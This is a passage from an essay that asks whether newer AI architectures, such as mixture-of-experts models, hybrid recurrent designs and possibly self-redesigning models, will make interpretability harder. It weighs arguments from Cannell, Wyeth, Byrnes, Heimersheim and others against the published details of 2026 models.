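- **More freedom to reorganise computation.** A model may choose which of its parts to use and how often. In the extreme case it could change its own architecture.

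A change that makes a model more general in one way can also add built-in structure. Designers who add sound to a language model have to decide how to divide the sound into pieces, which adds an assumption about the input. A mixture-of-experts model can send different tokens through different sub-networks, but only because its designers added a router and a set of experts.

### What the models of 2026 contain

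The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models from Google DeepMind, all transformers that read text as tokens and images as patches. All but the smallest alternate five layers that attend only to nearby tokens with one that attends to the whole text. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka finds that the largest version closely resembles its predecessor, apart from some refinements for long texts.

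Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, it attends to the whole text only in every fourth layer up to layer 92, and in layer 93. The other layers use linear attention, a recurrent design similar to Mamba. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites, similarly combines a transformer with Mamba.

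In several places, these designers removed or loosened something and put another kind of structure in its place:

| Part of the model | Earlier design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Image input, Gemma 4 12B | A separate network with 550 million parameters | One matrix multiplication per patch, plus the patch's coordinates |
| Sound input, Gemma 4 12B | A separate network with 305 million parameters | Chunks of 40 milliseconds, in order |
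| Whole-text attention, Kimi K3 | Position encodings | Information about order from the recurrent layers |
| Residual stream, Kimi K3 | Every earlier output counts equally | The model weights earlier outputs |
| MLP, Kimi K3 | One MLP for all tokens | A router picks 16 of 896 experts |

Gemma 4 12B comes closest to having fewer built-in assumptions about its input. It has no separate image network, unlike the next smaller and next larger models in the family, and it scored between them on all five image tests in the report. We can't tell how much, if at all, removing the network lowered its scores, because there is no 12B version with one to compare. But the model still receives images as patches of 48 by 48 pixels, with the pixels in each patch always in the same order. Its first step may even be easier to inspect than before, since a researcher can draw each unit's weights as a small colour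 picture.

Other designers still add layout information. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) describes a document model that is given two-dimensional patch positions and a marker at the end of each row to help it recover the page layout.

Dawes and colleagues describe a trend in how models that mix local or recurrent layers with whole-text attention encode position. The whole-text layers first had full position encodings, then partial ones, as in Gemma 4, and most recently none, as in Kimi K3. This trend seems to fit Sutton's argument. In experiments by Dawes and colleagues, however, models whose local layers had smaller windows predicted text better. This result, which they call preliminary, suggests that a strong assumption about nearby words was still useful in models of up to 350 million parameters.

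The change to the residual stream could affect researchers who inspect the model more. Suppose three earlier layers contribute 3, 5 and 2 to a number in the stream. In an ordinary transformer, the next layer receives their sum, 10. In Kimi K3, to simplify, it receives a weighted sum, so weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 would give 2.8. A researcher can still split the total into one part per layer, and can also print the weights. But patching one layer's output could also change the weights, which would make it hard to tell whether the new output or the new weights caused the effect.

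Routing between experts, which is now common, raises the same problem. In the Gemma report's June 2026 ranking, 11 of the 13 open models are mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K3's router can choose among about 7 × 10³³ sets of 16 experts. Barez and colleagues note that having so many possible pathways makes circuits harder to search for. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these designs share a common core, but that there is no agreement on more radical versions. One such version, which would share experts between layers, still lacks evidence from very large training runs.

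DiffusionGemma has more freedom in a different respect, because it can revise the words on its canvas in any order. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* says it is built on a Gemma 4 model and reports speeds above 1,100 tokens per second. Its designers changed the order in which it generates text but kept the tokens and the experts.

These models are therefore mostly moving towards different built-in structure rather than less. They accept more kinds of input and route computation more freely, but people still designed the parts. The strongest models may differ. Kimi acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, and the Gemma report leaves Claude Fable 5's type and size blank.

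### Models that redesign themselves

Jacob Cannell's 2021 essay *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* extends Sutton's history. He argues that researchers make their designs steadily more complicated until a simpler, more general one replaces them, as transformers did in language processing. People still design the architecture and the training algorithm, but he predicted that in the 2020s these would be learned too, and that models would reconfigure themselves to suit their data and computing power. His first conclusion for safety was that "Interpretability will fail".

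Cannell thus accepts that future models will have less built-in structure, in that they will be freer to reorganise computation. He also expects inspection to be expensive. In the comments he attributes this to an architecture that changes quickly and may be spread across several organisations, while spending on interpretability stays about the same. He adds that this was something of a worst case, and that inspection looks promising if the systems end up resembling brains.

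One reader expected self-organising systems to be easier to understand than current ones. The brain has regions for functions such as vision and hearing, and a network that organised itself might likewise separate computations that a transformer mixes in one stream. The reader also argued that because a network's parts must be able to use one another's results, its internal representations should stay consistent, and the model's own output layers should be able to translate any of them into words. Results from the looped model Huginn only partly support this, since what its output layers could decode depended on where in the loop researchers applied them.

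The models documented so far don't redesign themselves. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose its architecture through ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a design to measure its effect. They were limited mainly by the time needed to evaluate candidates. AI could speed up such work, and an early version of Kimi K3 already did most of its team's optimisation of GPU programs. But an architecture designed by AI could still be fixed and documented, and an inspector could then study it like any other.

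Cannell's forecast will be wrong if the leading models still have fixed architectures in 2030. Even if they do reorganise themselves, his conclusion about interpretability could be wrong if automated inspection becomes efficient enough to keep up with the changes.

### Difficulty that comes from learning

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn argues that models are hard to read because of the domain they learn, and that networks based on matrix multiplication are the most readable of the known routes to general intelligence. The alternatives include networks of spiking neurons, which don't fire in step with one another, and analog hardware, where reading the strength of a single connection could be a massive undertaking. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending chemical and mechanical computers for their locality. Switching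 to such hardware would give up a large advantage of ordinary networks, which is that anyone with a copy can read every weight and repeat any step exactly.

1a3orn argues that structure doesn't make much difference to interpretability, so the argument doesn't depend on whether future models will have less of it. A model that predicts text as well as a transformer but is far easier to understand would be evidence against this view. Weight-sparse transformers come closest, but they are small models trained on Python code. The essay's prediction is about models that match large transformers on all human text, and nobody has built one that is easy to understand.

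Cole Wyeth, in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), expects even a short, elegant learning algorithm to become opaque as it learns and modifies itself. He calls this intuitive speculation and gives several reasons:

- The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but the trained network is very complicated.
- Shane Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself.
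- Data that nobody can compress any further looks like random noise.
- Blum's speedup theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program there is a faster one.

The middle two reasons limit how short a capable model can be, but a long description can still be well organised. An encyclopaedia contains many facts that no short rule could generate, and it is easy to use because it has an index. A compressed file looks like noise only to someone without the program that unpacks it. One commenter pointed out that the ever faster programs in Blum's theorem rely on tables of facts that no program could compute, so the theorem may have little bearing on software that anyone could build.

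Wyeth accepts that structure visible at the start may not last, even if designers keep building it in. The spatially arranged weights of the curve detectors are evidence against this, because they reflect a prior that still helps people inspect the network after training. But a convolutional network can't modify its own architecture, so this example doesn't test his claim about learners that can.

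Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, proposes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* that more than 90% of the human brain produces nothing useful until it learns to. He stresses that this part's learning rules and large-scale wiring are innate. A system can therefore have a lot of architecture and still store what it learns in a form that nobody has labelled.

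Some of the brain's wiring also seems to be random on a small scale. In the cerebellum, for example, tiny cells mix nearby inputs in many different ways before any learning takes place. Byrnes notes that similar wiring varies even between genetically identical fruit flies, so a map of one fly's connections won't fully match another's. An artificial network would be easier to inspect, because even its random weights are stored in the model's file.

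Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability. Some learned skills, such as a charismatic salesperson's, may be impossible to put into words. There could be millions of learned concepts to examine. A brain-like AI would keep learning, so any analysis would go out of date. And a developer who kept pausing the system to study it might lose out to a less careful firm running 100,000 copies at full speed.

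He says that whether such an AI would be easier to read than a language model is a red herring, because these problems would remain either way. He therefore accepts that inspection will take a lot of work, but doesn't attribute this to missing structure. Tools that reliably labelled millions of concepts and kept up with a system as it learned would be evidence against his view. Automatic descriptions of features already exist, but their scores are often similar for trained and random networks.

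### Understanding a first model

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the study of single weights in sparse transformers, doesn't think interpretability methods need to work on every architecture. In *Why I’m not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods*, he argues that the biggest hurdle is to understand even one AI that produces advanced language. Nobody can write an ordinary program that speaks English, or explain how GPT-2 does it. He expects the second such model to be much easier to understand than the first.

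Heimersheim can accept that methods depend on the architecture and that future architectures will differ, because he expects adapting the methods to take modest effort. He would be wrong if researchers understood one capable language model and then needed just as long to understand the next design. Researchers can't test this yet. The work on Mamba is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because Mamba, like transformers, has a residual stream.

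Of the three readers who replied, one agreed but values methods that work across architectures, because this is a weak sign that a method has found the learned algorithm and not a detail of one implementation. This reader believes that different architectures trained on the same data learn similar algorithms to some extent. The evidence is mixed, since even two families of transformers can complete names in rather different ways.

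Another reader suggested that people who ask for such methods usually find it very plausible that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence. If they don't, studying them would teach us about systems weaker than the ones we need to understand. This objection requires future models to be different, but not to have less built-in structure. A language model that scaled up to general intelligence without a major redesign would count against it.

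The remaining reply is that people may need only one readable model at each level of capability, as long as they can make a good case for using it. This makes the amount of structure in future models partly a choice.

### Choosing a readable design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long favoured such a choice in medicine. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* reported in 2023 that US regulators had authorised at least 581 AI models involved in medical decisions, many of them impossible for doctors to inspect. Rudin's team set out to show that even neural networks for vision can be turned into models whose reasoning people can follow.

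Barez and colleagues list several ways to build readability into language models, such as limiting how many features, weights or attention links a model can use. The obstacle is the extra computing power, which for weight-sparse transformers is at least a hundredfold increase. By comparison, Kimi puts the efficiency gain from K2 to K3 at about 2.5 times, including gains from better training and data. Five gains of that size would multiply to about 98, so a company that accepted a hundredfold increase in computing power would give up roughly five such steps.

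Opaque models also take resources to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that setting up one circuit-tracing method for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. But a developer can release an opaque model without interpreting it, whereas a readable design takes extra resources before there is anything to sell.

In the discussion of Cannell's essay, a reader proposed a cheaper option: developers could train a large model to be easy for smaller models with other designs to imitate, in the hope that this also makes its internal representations easier for people to understand. Companies would have a commercial reason to try this, because they already want to copy the abilities of large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The reader had no experimental evidence that what is easy for a small network to imitate is also easy for a person to understand.
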